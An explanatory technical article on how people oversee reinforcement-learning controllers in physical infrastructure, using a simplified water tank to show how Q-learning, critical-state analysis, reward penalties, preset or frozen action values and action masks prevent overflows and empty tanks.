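# Human oversight of reinforcement-learning controllers in physical infrastructure

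## How a learning controller works and where a human can act on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers and researchers have applied it to power grids, heating and cooling in buildings, battery storage and water management (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In these systems a bad action can flood a street, black out a district or ruin a machine, and a program that learns by trial usually discovers that an action is bad by taking it. Human oversight means that people identify dangerous situations in advance, build their own judgements into the controller, stop actions before they reach the equipment, and inspect what the controller has learned before relying on it. Each of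 these measures acts on a particular part of the learning system, so this section describes those parts first.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually call the controller the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the controller receives the state, a description of the plant's current condition such as a water level, and sends an action, such as opening a valve. The plant then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and the controller learns by changing the policy to collect more reward over the long run.

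The discount factor defines "the long run." It is a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward a hundred steps away keeps more than a third of its weight if γ is 0.99, while a reward three steps away keeps only a thousandth if γ is 0.1. By picking γ, the designer decides how far in the future a danger can be and still affect the controller's present choice.

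An action value, or Q-value, is the controller's estimate of the total future reward, discounted in this way, from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. Accurate action values make the policy trivial, since the controller need only take the action with the highest value. Q-learning is a method for obtaining them from experience. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, usually starts every entry at zero, and after each step changes one entry:

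Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the plant's state when the controller took action a, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value currently in the table for any action a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence, which is the reward plus the discounted best value of the next state. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, is the share of that gap that one update closes. If the step ends the run, the max term counts as zero because there are no future rewards.

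A controller that always took the highest-valued action would keep repeating whatever first looked good. To avoid this, it explores by sometimes taking actions whose results it does not yet know well. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Under the softmax rule, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where a low temperature τ concentrates the choice on the highest-valued action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the two rules for a pair of actions, with ε at 0.1 and τ at 1. When the estimated values are 4.9 and 5.1, softmax takes the worse action 45% of the time and epsilon-greedy 5%. When they are 1 and 9, softmax almost never takes the worse action, but epsilon-greedy still takes it 5% of the time because its random choices do not depend on the size of the difference.

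### A water tank

In *Benchmarking the Performance of Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Agents*, a master's thesis at Swansea University, Welham (2023) trained controllers to keep a simulated water tank half full. This target balances the risk of an overflow, which can damage the surroundings, against the risk of an empty tank, which cuts off customers. People who work with water systems told him that demand peaks at around 08:00 and 20:00, and he built those peaks into the hardest version of the task.

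A simplified version of his tank has whole-number levels from 0 to 20 and a target of 10. The valve on the inflow is either open or closed. In normal demand an open valve raises the level by 1 per step and a closed valve lowers it by 1. In peak demand the customers draw more than the inflow can replace, so that the level falls by 1 with the valve open and by 2 with it closed. A level above 20 stands for an overflow, and the level cannot fall below 0. The state consists of the level and the kind of demand, which makes 42 states within the tank's range and, with two actions, 84 action values. (Welham's own model used flow rates, a tank geometry and, in some versions, valve positions in tenths.)

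The reward comes from a utility function, which scores each level h:

U(h) = 100 − (h − 10)² − (overflow)²

The overflow is h − 20 if the level is above 20, and zero otherwise. The reward for a step is the change in utility, U(new level) − U(old level). At level 19 the utility is 100 − 81 = 19, at level 20 it is 100 − 100 = 0, and at level 21 it is 100 − 121 − 1 = −22. The table shows what happens when the controller opens the valve near the top of the tank during normal demand. Its last column is the action value Q-learning would converge to with Welham's discount factor of 0.1, if demand stayed normal and the controller then steered the level back towards 10.

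| Level before | Level after | Utility after | Reward | Settled value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 18 | 36 | −15 | −13.4 |
| 18 | 19 | 19 | −17 | −15.1 |
| 19 | 20 | 0 | −19 | −16.9 |
| 20 | 21 (overflow) | −22 | −22 | −19.6 |

Adding the unit of water that fills the tank to the brim gives a reward of −19, and adding the next unit, which spills, gives −22. The overflow term accounts for only one point of that 22-point penalty, and the rest is the ordinary penalty for being far from the target. Welham's description of the utility curve as very steep and very negative outside the tank's range is fair for a large excursion, since U(30) is −400, but the first unit of overflow is the one that matters to the people standing next to the tank. Because the reward is a change in utility, a controller that overflows the tank and then closes the valve loses 22 and regains 22, so the spill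 does not change the episode's total reward before discounting. Draining the last unit of water gives −19, the same as filling the tank to the brim, although only draining it leaves customers without supply.

Q-learning can still find a good policy. At level 20 in normal demand, the value of closing the valve settles at about +20.9, compared with −19.6 for opening it, so a trained controller will close it. The weakness is in how the controller learns this. Suppose the table starts with all zeros and the learning rate is 0.5, as in Welham. On the first visit to level 20 the two entries are equal, and either exploration rule opens the valve half the time. If it opens, the water overflows, the reward is −22, and the entry for opening falls from 0 to −11. Softmax with a temperature of 1 would then repeat the mistake about once in 60,000 visits while the entry for closing is still zero. Epsilon-greedy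 with ε at 0.1 would repeat it on one visit in twenty for as long as ε stays there. Neither rule prevents the first overflow, because until it happens the table doesn't distinguish between the two actions.

### Tables and networks

A table of 84 numbers fits on a sheet of paper, but a more detailed state makes the table much larger. Welham recorded the level to two decimal places, which gives 2,000 levels, and he calculates that adding the time of day to the second would give 172.8 million states, most of which training would never reach. When a table would be this large, designers replace it with a neural network that computes the values from the state. Deep Q-networks do this while keeping the Q-learning update, but Murphy explains that their estimates may diverge where a table's would settle.

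The other kind of controller that Welham trained, an actor-critic network, has two parts, usually both neural networks. The actor takes the state and produces a probability for each action. The critic estimates how good a state or an action is, and training uses those estimates to shift the actor's probabilities towards better actions. In a table, updating the value of opening the valve at level 20 leaves the value at level 19 unchanged, and a person can read or overwrite either one. In a network, the same weights produce every output, so one training step changes the estimates for many states, including states the plant has never been in. This lets a network handle 172.8 million states, but it also means that the critic can give a confident rating to an action nobody has tried, and that no single number inside it corresponds to "open the valve at level 20".

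Welham prefers the table for this reason, and argues that a table which starts at zero cannot hold a falsely high value for an untried action. But zero is itself too high wherever every real outcome is a loss, as it is for the tank in peak demand. Suppose the level is 2 and the controller opens the valve. The level drops to 1, the reward is 19 − 36 = −17, and the entry for opening falls to −8.5. The entry for closing is still zero, so the next time the tank is at level 2 in peak demand, closing the valve has the highest value in the table. Closing it empties the tank. The controller can make this mistake without random exploration.

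### Why trial and error is different in a plant

Standard teaching code for Q-learning is written as if failure did no harm. The listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, runs 10,000 episodes of up to 200 steps by default and resets the environment to a starting state at the beginning of each episode. Welham went further in his simulation and trained on randomly chosen actions from randomly chosen states, with 10,000 samples for simple problems and 100 million for the one with demand peaks. In the simplified tank, 10,000 samples spread evenly over the 84 state-action pairs would include about 119 in which the valve opens on a full tank in normal demand. He could do this because, as he notes, trying unknown actions in dangerous states does no damage in simulation. An operator cannot set a real tank to level 20 to see what happens, or get the water back afterwards.

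Murphy states that tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the correct values only if the controller tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The guarantee therefore requires the controller to repeat catastrophic actions, meaning those the overseer will not accept even once, including the ones that cause the overflow. Something other than the controller's own experience has to supply the value of such an action or stop the action from reaching the plant.

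Designers usually train a controller in simulation first. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats this as one of the standard cases, since safety, cost or time often rule out free interaction with the real system, and calls the difference between the simulation and the real domain the "reality gap", as is common. However, a good simulator may not exist. According to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), building one can be extremely difficult, and without one the controller has to do all its exploring on the real system, where designers cannot ignore safety during training. Research simulators also commonly leave out delays, hidden parts of the system, and consequences for bad actions, according to *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020).

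*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that engineers trained directly on live cooling systems, without a simulator. The engineers could not always predict which actions would break a plant's operating constraints, so they added handwritten rules to reduce the violations. Improvements to the controller were also hard to verify, because a fair comparison would have meant running two versions side by side for a long time, which was not feasible during the live experiments.

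Where a simulator does exist, the concern is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. Welham says his controllers would still face two such shifts before they could run a real tank, one from theoretical to measured demand and the other from a simulated tank to a physical one, and that neither controller is ready for deployment. His simulation assumes that the valve moves instantly and that customers behave the same way every day of the week, with no surge at half-time in a football match. Small assumptions like these can make a value that is correct in simulation dangerous in use. In the simplified tank, closing the valve at level 20 is worth about +20.9. If a real valve takes one full step to close, the same command on a tank that is still filling lets it overflow, a risk that the stored +20.9 does not reflect. Welham proposes having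 a person who can take over when the controller first goes into use, but he did not test that arrangement.

### Where a person can act

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) offers a framework for where a human can intervene in a learning system. In it, the agent is a function that takes a state and a reward and returns an action. A protocol program sits between the agent and its environment. It has the same inputs and output as the agent, and it can consult both the agent and a human before passing anything on. The human interacts with the agent only through this program, and both agent and environment can remain black boxes. The protocol can alter the states, actions or rewards that pass through it, separately or in any combination. Abel and colleagues tried the framework in simple games, with a program standing in for the human.

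On the state channel, the person changes the description of the plant that the controller receives. An operator of the tank could add a signal that peak demand is about to begin, so that the controller can fill the tank in time. Simplifying the state is riskier. If the program rounded the level to the nearest five, levels 18, 19 and 20 would share one entry, and that entry would mix the value of a harmless opening with that of one that causes an overflow. Training in simulation also fits the framework. The program feeds the controller simulated states and rewards until the person judges it ready, then connects it to the real system.

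The action channel allows a person to stop an action before it has any effect. In Abel and colleagues' example, a grid game, some squares contain lava and carry a reward of −200. When the agent tries to step into one, the human sends no action to the game, tells the agent that it is still on its old square, and returns a reward of −200 or lower. The agent is not told that anyone intervened. For a tank controller whose table is all zeros, a report of "still at level 20, reward −200" would move the entry for opening the valve to −100 without any water being spilled. Unlike the game, however, the tank cannot be paused, because customers go on drawing water while the command is withheld. The valve must be in some position, so the overseer has to choose a fallback action to send in place of the blocked one. If the fallback is to close the valve, the true level after the step is 19, and a message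 reporting 20 is false.

A person can correct the scoring through the reward channel. Subtracting a further 1,000 points for any overflow would repair the fault in the tank's reward, and it takes one line of code. But the controller receives this penalty only after the tank has overflowed, so it discourages later overflows without preventing the first. A subtler use is potential-based shaping, which adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to each reward, where φ is any score that the designer assigns to states. This leaves the best policy unchanged. Murphy notes that when the controller stores its values in a table, shaping has the same effect as starting the values of each state at φ, so a designer can give the controller a head start through the rewards alone. Since φ depends only on the state, opening and closing the valve at level 20 get the same starting value. An extension called potential-based advice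 also scores actions.

The remaining place to intervene is the stored value itself. Before the controller takes its first step, a person can write −100 into the entry for opening the valve at level 20. This can be a preset value, which later learning can change, or a frozen value, which stays fixed. Either would steer a controller that chooses the highest-valued action away from the overflow on the first visit, before any loss. The amount of protection depends on the exploration rule. Under softmax, the entry makes the action extremely rare, but epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1 still opens the valve on one visit in twenty, however low the entry is.

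Writing to stored values requires access to the inside of the learner. Abel and colleagues' framework excludes any protocol that depends on knowing the agent's learning algorithm or internal representation, and the only initialisation it claims to cover is the limited kind that shaping provides. An operator who buys a sealed controller from a supplier can therefore work on states, actions and rewards, while the team that built it can also edit the values. In an actor-critic controller, that team can edit the policy too, because the actor holds it separately. Xiao and colleagues use the term policy shaping for human feedback that changes the policy update directly. Advice written for one learning algorithm can exploit its details, but engineers must rework the advice when they change the algorithm. A protocol that treats the controller as a black box carries over to the next one, but its guidance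 takes no account of what the controller already has in its table or how it explores.

Which interventions work also depends on whether the controller is still learning. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides human involvement into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. It places the banning of actions in the learning phase and leaves developers to decide at deployment whether the controller keeps learning or uses a fixed policy. Once the policy is fixed, changing the reward does not affect what the controller does, so a person who wants the valve to behave differently has to change the state, the action or the stored value.

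## Identifying the critical states

A critical state is one in which at least one available action leads to unacceptable harm, or from which harm will soon be unavoidable. Engineers must identify these states before anyone can assign values to them or block actions in them. They first list the outcomes they will not accept. For each outcome, they work backwards through the plant's physics to the last state from which the controller can still avoid it, add a margin for sensor error and delay, and record each critical state with a fallback action.

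The method is older than learning controllers. The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group set it out for tanks at working fuel depots in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. According to Ramsden's *Buncefield Process Safety Report* (2010), the group published this guidance in December 2009, on the fourth anniversary of the Buncefield depot fire and explosion, and regulators expected sites to adopt its measures where practicable. The group wrote the guidance for conventional control systems, but the method also applies to learning controllers because the speed at which a tank fills doesn't depend on what opened the valve.

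### From the overflow back to the last safe level

Even "overflow" needs a careful definition. The guidance gives the example of two fuel tanks with walls 20 m high. The first has a plain fixed roof and is overfull when the liquid reaches the top of the wall. The second also has a roof floating on the fuel. This floating roof hits a stiffening spar when the level reaches 19.5 m, so damage begins half a metre below the level at which fuel could spill. Both tanks fill at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and the flow may take two minutes to stop after the automatic cut-off acts. In that time, 40 cubic metres can enter and raise the level by 0.08 m. The cut-off should therefore be set at 19.92 m in the first tank and 19.42 m in the second.

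In the simplified water tank, if the valve closes instantly, the controller can cause an overflow only by opening the valve at level 20 in normal demand. If the valve instead takes three steps to close and, in the worst case, lets the full flow through until it is shut, the controller has to act earlier. After a close command at level 18, the water rises to 21 and the tank overflows. After a close command at 17, it stops at 20, the brim. So 17 is the highest level at which closing an open valve still prevents an overflow. Leaving the valve open at that level is the catastrophic action, although no water spills until four steps later.

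A program can do the same calculation for a larger plant. It marks every failure state, then marks each state where every available action can lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. The marked states are lost, and the critical states where a choice still matters are the unmarked ones with at least one action leading to a marked state.

For the tank, the state now has to include the valve's position: open, closed, or one or two steps from shut. Assume that the valve opens at once and that a closing valve cannot reverse. In normal demand the program then finds six lost states:

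- level 20 with the valve open or still closing
- level 19 with the valve open or two steps from shut
- level 18 with the valve open

A choice remains in five more states: level 17 with the valve open, and levels 17 to 20 with it closed, where opening it would lead to a lost state or directly to an overflow. A three-step delay therefore increases the number of dangerous states from one to eleven.

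The calculation doesn't require an exact model of demand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a 100-litre hot-water tank as an example for its automatic shield. The inflow through an open valve is between 1 and 2 litres a second, customers draw between 0 and 1, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With the highest inflow and no demand, opening the valve adds 6 litres before it can be closed again. The level has to stay below 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. In the simplified tank, the last safe level would drop from 17 to 14 if demand could fall so low that an open valve raised the level by 2 a step.

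The next margin covers sensor error and delay. If the level sensor can be wrong by 1 and its reading arrives one step late, a reading of 15 may mean a true level of 17, so the controller has to send the close command at 15. The fuel guidance adds allowances for surges during filling and for liquid that expands as it warms. These margins reduce the tank's usable capacity, so the guidance recommends setting the normal filling level as close to the alarm as possible without causing false alarms.

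A learning controller may leave very little margin, because the reward often favours running close to the limit. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, trained a controller on a simulated submarine cooling loop and rewarded it for each heater it kept on. The temperature limit was 338 K. According to a decision tree fitted to its actions, the controller switched heaters off in one leg of the loop only above about 337.5 K. It was trained with reading errors of 1 K. In tests, once the initial transient had passed, it kept the temperature below the limit with errors of 4 K but not with larger ones. An engineer who expected errors of 4 K would start the critical region at 334 K rather than rely on the controller's tolerance.

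Finally, each entry needs a fallback action that works when the ordinary remedy has failed. The fuel guidance excludes any equipment that the analysis assumes to be broken, and its two minutes include the time to close a second, remotely operated valve if the first does not respond. For a water tank, closing the inflow valve is a sound fallback if the controller has made a bad choice. If that valve has jammed, the entry needs a separate isolating valve or a drain.

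### Harms whose cause lies many steps earlier

A controller can still prevent the overflow four steps before it happens. It must act much earlier to keep the tank from running dry, because during peak demand the level falls by 1 a step even with the valve open. If a peak lasts 12 steps, the tank must hold at least 13 when the peak begins to have any water left at the end. The controller's target is only 10, so it has to start filling the tank three steps before the peak. If the level is still 10 two steps before the peak, the tank will run dry fourteen steps later whatever the controller does.

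A list of levels and kinds of demand can't include this danger, because "Level 10, normal demand" is the ideal state for most of the day and a lost state just before the peak. Listing it would forbid the controller's own target, but customers lose their supply if the engineers leave it off. The engineers have to add the time until the next peak to the state, which makes the entry a condition on two variables together. The controller's learned values won't show the danger either, because with Welham's discount factor of 0.1, a loss more than ten steps away counts for less than a ten-billionth of its size.

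With that variable added, the tank's list looks like this:

| State | Action to exclude | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open, reading 15 or higher | Leave it open | Close it |
| Valve closed, reading 15 or higher | Open it | Keep it closed |
| Valve closed, normal demand, level plus steps until the peak is 14 or less | Keep it closed | Open it |

The bottom row has a limit of 14 because a step with the valve closed uses up one unit of water and one step of filling time, which would leave a total of 12. The row has no sensor margin yet, and if the engineers gave it a margin of 2, it would conflict with the row above. At a reading of 15 one step before the peak, the two rows together would rule out both opening the valve and keeping it closed, so the engineers would have to decide which harm is worse.

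### What hazard analysis supplies and what it misses

Process engineers already have ways to find candidate critical states. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of designers and operators examines the plant section by section and considers what would happen after deviations such as more flow, no flow or a high level. Every deviation with a serious consequence gives them a state to work backwards from.

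The fuel guidance applies the same idea to human error. It has sites list each task in which a mistake could start an overflow, including tasks during filling, emptying, transfers, maintenance and abnormal operation. In its example, an operator opens the wrong valve and sends fuel to a tank without enough room for it. Poor labels, a single radio channel and inexperienced staff make the mistake more likely. A learning controller that operates the same valves can make the same mistake, so the site's existing list of critical tasks is a good place to start.

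A related method scores each component's possible failures. Chambers (2025) applies it to an AI-guided vehicle, giving each failure three scores and multiplying them to get a total. A vision system that misreads its surroundings gets 9, 5 and 7, for a total of 315. A route planner that has not learned properly, for instance because it explored too little in training, gets 7, 4 and 6, for a total of 168. These totals help a team decide where to look first, but a single entry covers everything the planner has learned and does not identify the situations in which the vehicle would choose badly.

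These methods are weakest where a controller combines harmless actions in a way no operator would. Under normal demand the simplified tank's level is always changing, so a controller that has learned to stay at 10 will keep opening and closing an instant valve on alternate steps. Each action is safe, but the repetition wears out the valve, and a worn valve that sticks open floods the tank. A team reviewing how people run the tank has little reason to consider this pattern. Mason (2018) gave unpredictable actions as a reason why reinforcement learning had so far had little appeal in safety-critical systems. A team can find more of these patterns by running the trained controller in simulation, studying the sequences of actions it produces, and repeating the hazard analysis on them. The team would have to do this again after each retraining.

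### How the list grows

The simplified tank began with 42 states. Including the valve's four positions raises that to 168. If a step lasts 15 minutes and peaks begin every twelve hours, replacing the kind of demand with one of the 48 positions in the twelve-hour cycle raises it to 4,032. The submarine controller received seven variables: the current and two previous temperatures in each of two legs, and the vessel's angle. If each variable could take ten values, there would be ten million states. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) describes a simulated power grid with 36 substations and a state of 1,266 numbers. If each number could take only two values, the number of states would have 382 digits.

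Adding variables to the state is less of a problem when the danger depends on only a few of them. The top two rows of the tank's table use only the valve's position and the level reading, so they stay the same length however many other variables the state contains. The condition for a harm like the empty tank does get longer, because each distant cause adds another variable to it.

One remedy is to merge neighbouring states into coarser cells. Welham suggests recording the level to the nearest 0.1 and the time to the nearest minute, which would cut his 172.8 million states to 288,000, though he notes that this still performs poorly once more variables are added. For safety, a merged cell has to be as restricted as its most dangerous state. For example, if the tank's program rounds levels to the nearest five, the cell for 13 to 17 contains level 17, where the controller must send the close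 command. Ignoring sensor error, the controller then has to send the command from 13 upwards, four levels lower than necessary without rounding.

The loss is much greater if the engineers merge states first and calculate afterwards. A program that tracks only the cell has to assume that the water is at the top of it, so each step with the valve open could carry the tank into the next cell up. Starting from the cell for 8 to 12, three steps of closing could end in an overflow. The last safe cell is 3 to 7, and even there the controller cannot leave the valve open, because the next step might take the water to 8. It would have to start closing the valve at level 3, and the tank would never reach its target of 10. Alshiekh and colleagues also require a simplified model to allow for everything the real plant might do, and their shield forbids some actions that might have been harmless. The engineers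 should therefore do the backward calculation at the finest resolution their computers can handle and merge states only afterwards.

### Letting a program nominate the states

For a power grid, researchers identify the critical states with a rule instead of a list. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the loading of a line as the power flowing through it divided by its thermal limit. In the simulated grids that most of this research uses, a run ends if any customer load or generator loses its connection.

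In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) have their controller act only when the highest loading on any line or transformer reaches a set threshold. A neural network trained on simulated outcomes then predicts the highest loading one step after each possible action. The program keeps the 64 or 512 actions (depending on the grid) with the lowest predictions, and the controller chooses among them, with a further preference for low predicted loading (the "Gibbs prior" of the title). *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of simulated test grids, also uses the controller only above a similar threshold, an approach drawn from earlier competition entries and operators' expertise. Below the threshold, a fixed rule returns the grid to its original layout.

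Dogoulis and Cordy tested their controller on five unseen weeks in each of three simulated grids. It kept the smallest grid, with 14 substations, running for all 2,017 five-minute steps. On the 36-substation grid it lasted 1,774 steps on average, compared with 1,391 for a learned controller without the risk predictions. On the largest it lasted 435 steps, about a day and a half, compared with 113 without the predictions and 718 for a specialised controller adapted from a competition winner. These comparisons measure how well the controller ranks actions. Dogoulis and Cordy don't give the threshold's value or compare different thresholds, so their results don't show how many dangerous moments the gate misses.

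A gate that activates the controller only when a line's present loading exceeds a threshold is likely to miss harms with distant causes. In the largest grid, a simulated attacker can disconnect up to three lines at a time. The gate would leave the controller idle if every line were below the threshold, even when losing one line would overload the rest. Grid equipment also has a cooldown period after each switching, when nobody can switch it again, so an earlier action may block the one now needed.

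Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*, look a few steps ahead instead. Their Hazard Indicator for a state s is the sum, over all failure states f, of the probability of reaching f from s within l steps:

H(s) = Σ h(f | s)

Their Risk Indicator multiplies each probability by the cost of that failure. In a simulated grid of 60 squares with random moves and l = 3, a square next to the only failure state scored about 0.33. During training, the program switched from random exploration to guided moves whenever the indicator passed a threshold of 0.12 or 0.33. This reduced or eliminated failures, depending on the threshold.

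They also simulated a system that guides patients through a nuclear medicine department, with 14 states and l = 1. A threshold of 0.33 prevented every failure during training, while 0.50 only made failures rarer. The method assumes discrete states that the program can fully observe, and somebody has to supply the probabilities.

The choice of l matters a great deal in a plant with delays. When the tank's slow valve is open, demand is normal and the controller chooses at random, setting l = 3 gives level 18 a score of 1, because overflow is certain, but gives level 17 a score of 0, because the water needs four steps to spill. The indicator gives no warning at level 17, the last level where a warning would help. With l = 4, level 17 scores 0.75. The look-ahead has to be longer than the slowest remedy takes, but Fiorino and colleagues found that a very large l makes the indicator less useful,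 and they advise keeping the look-ahead close to the failure states. An indicator set that way would miss the cause of an empty tank, which lies fourteen steps before the failure.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) define the criticality of a moment as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace a trained controller's own for n steps. Measuring this takes repeated simulation, so in operation they estimate it from a quicker measure and convert the result into a safety margin, the number of random actions the system can take before the loss is likely to exceed a set tolerance. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the losses. Supervising only those moments would save a great deal of attention but miss more than half the losses, which is too many for infrastructure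 where a single loss could be a flood.

The measure also depends on the reward, and Welham's reward penalises a spill only slightly more than a full tank. With an instant valve, one random action loses an expected 20.2 points at level 20 and 17.8 at level 19, so the program would rank the two states almost equally. The extra 1,000-point penalty for an overflow raises the expected loss at level 20 to about 520 and leaves the loss at level 19 unchanged. The program can therefore pick out the overflow only after a person has identified it as unacceptable.

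## Setting action values by hand in a table

Once engineers have listed the critical states and the action to exclude in each, there are four ways to add this list to a controller that uses a table of action values. They can enter a low number for the excluded action as a preset value, which later learning may change. They can enter it as a frozen value, which the program skips whenever it updates the table. They can leave the table unedited and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the harm occurs. Or they can use an action mask, a rule that removes the action from the choices in that state whatever its value.

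These four devices are easy to confuse because a fully trained controller may behave the same way under any of them. Their effects differ during learning, when the first overflow or empty tank is most likely.

| Device | What it prevents | When it wears off | Effect on neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset value | The first trial and later ones, if the controller picks the highest value | A little with each trial of the action | None while the state still has a good action |
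| Frozen value | The same trials as a preset | Never, even if the number is wrong | The same as a preset, but permanent |
| Reward penalty | Repeats of the harm, but not its first occurrence | Not while the penalty stays in the reward | Lowers the values of actions that lead to the harm, by less at each step back |
| Action mask | Every trial, including random ones | When someone removes the rule | None, if updates also ignore the masked entry |

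### An untried action that looks best

The earlier example of the tank at level 2 in peak demand shows why a table may need hand-set values. At the last step of the peak, one trial of opening the valve stores a value of −8.5. Closing the valve would empty the tank and earn −36, but its value in the table is still 0 because the controller has not tried it. A controller that always takes the action with the highest value will therefore close the valve on its next visit, and one that uses softmax with a temperature of 1 will do so 99.98% of the time.

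The example contradicts Welham, who held that a table of zeros cannot contain a false positive. An entry can indeed rise above zero only after the controller has collected some positive reward, but the problem extends beyond level 2. In peak demand, both valve settings earn a negative reward at every level from 1 to 10, so an untried action looks better than any the controller has tried over about half the tank's range. According to the textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, starting values that are too high can make actions look good for a long time without evidence.

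The tank's controller can correct this error only by emptying the tank. Closing the valve once lowers the value of closing to −18. The value of opening settles at about −15.1, so a controller that always takes the highest value never closes the valve in that state again. However, it has to correct every entry separately. In Welham's demand problem, the controller also receives the time of day to the nearest hundredth of an hour, which gives 2,400 different times, and emptying the tank at 08:30 doesn't change the entry for 20:30.

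Suppose instead that an engineer writes −100 into the entry for closing before learning starts. On the first visit, the controller compares 0 with −100 and opens the valve. The entry for opening falls to −8.5, then to between −12 and −13 on the next visit, and eventually settles near −15.1. It never comes close to −100, so a controller that always takes the highest value never empties the tank from this state. The engineer can set the entry for closing at all 2,400 times of day with one short loop.

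The preset has to be lower than any value the other actions could have. If no step can lose more than R points, no action value can fall below −R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The largest loss in the simplified tank is the 36 points for closing the valve at level 2. With a discount factor of 0.1, no value can fall below −40, so a preset of −100 is low enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is −3,600. Actual values in the tank would stay well above that, but an engineer who hasn't calculated them should choose a preset below −3,600.

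Presetting a value makes the table less useful for explaining the controller's decisions. Welham's program explains its decisions by showing the value of each action, and he tells operators that non-zero values mean the controller has tried both actions. An entry of −100 that someone typed in would be non-zero even if the controller had never tried that action. The program can avoid this confusion by counting the trials of each action in a second table and showing the operator which values a person set.

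### When a preset wears off

Each time the controller tries an action, it replaces a fraction α of the old entry, called the learning rate, with new evidence. After n trials, the preset keeps a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. Ten trials leave 0.1% of the preset at a learning rate of 0.5 and 35% at a rate of 0.1. Some designers use a learning rate of 1 for the first trial, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. This schedule satisfies the usual condition for convergence, but the first trial erases the preset.

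A controller that always takes the action with the highest value won't try one with a low preset value, so it never changes that preset. Training in simulation poses a greater risk to the presets. Welham used 100 million random samples for his hardest problem. Spread evenly over the tank's 4,032 states, counting valve positions and time, that many samples would update each entry about 12,000 times. If an engineer wrote the presets before this training, it would overwrite them all.

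Overwriting the preset does no harm at level 2, because the reward already reflects the danger. The value of closing the valve settles at about −33.9, well below the −15.1 for opening it. But at level 10, three steps before a 12-step peak, the controller has to open the valve or the tank will later run dry. With a discount factor of 0.1, the values of opening the valve and keeping it closed both settle at about −0.9, because the loss is too far in the future to noticeably affect them. If the engineer presets "keep it closed" at −100, ten updates in simulation raise it to about −1.0. Softmax with a temperature of 1 would then keep the valve closed on 48% of visits. Training therefore overwrites the presets that people most need, which are those for harms the reward doesn't capture.

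The engineer can write the presets after the simulation has finished, or freeze the entries. Freezing takes one extra line in the update to check whether the entry is on the list, but experience can't then correct a mistake. If the owner fits a faster valve, frozen entries based on the old one will keep the water lower than necessary until someone edits them.

Frozen values can also settle a conflict that a mask cannot. At a reading of 15 one step before the peak, the safety margins described earlier would rule out both opening the valve and keeping it closed, so a mask built from them would leave the controller with no action. If the engineers decide that an overflow is worse than an empty tank, they can freeze opening at −1,000 and keeping the valve closed at −500, and the controller will keep the valve closed.

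### What random exploration does to a low value

Low values protect the plant only to the extent that the controller uses them to choose actions. Epsilon-greedy exploration ignores how low a value is, so with ε at 0.05 and two actions, the controller takes the forbidden action on 2.5% of visits to the state. The chance that it has done so at least once passes 50% on the 28th visit.

Under softmax, a larger gap between two action values makes the worse action less likely. Its probability is 1/(1 + exp(gap/τ)), where τ is the temperature, so a probability of one in a million requires a gap of about 13.8 times the temperature. At level 2, the preset of −100 is 91.5 below the entry of −8.5. That gap is far more than enough at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 10 it leaves a probability of about one in 9,400. Designers often start with a high temperature and lower it as learning proceeds,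 so a preset gives the least protection at the start.

Some exploration rules go further and favour actions that the controller has rarely tried. *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* describes one called the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to each action value. A common form of the bonus is

C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of trials of the action and C is a constant. An action with no trials has an infinite bonus, so the controller will try it early however low its preset. The more successfully people have kept the controller away from an action, the more strongly this rule pushes the controller towards it.

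An action mask avoids all these problems because the program removes the action before the exploration rule chooses. Engineers who want the ranking that frozen values provide can mask the excluded action wherever a safe alternative exists and use frozen values only where every action does some harm. A person can also add rules to the mask while the plant is running.

### How far a warning travels

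Writing −1,000 into one entry usually doesn't make the controller more careful in the states that lead there. The Q-learning update passes back only the highest value in the next state, so, as *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* explains, a state looks bad only when all its actions have low values. At level 2, the best action is opening the valve, so the controller learns the same values for level 3 whether the entry for closing is −36 or −1,000.

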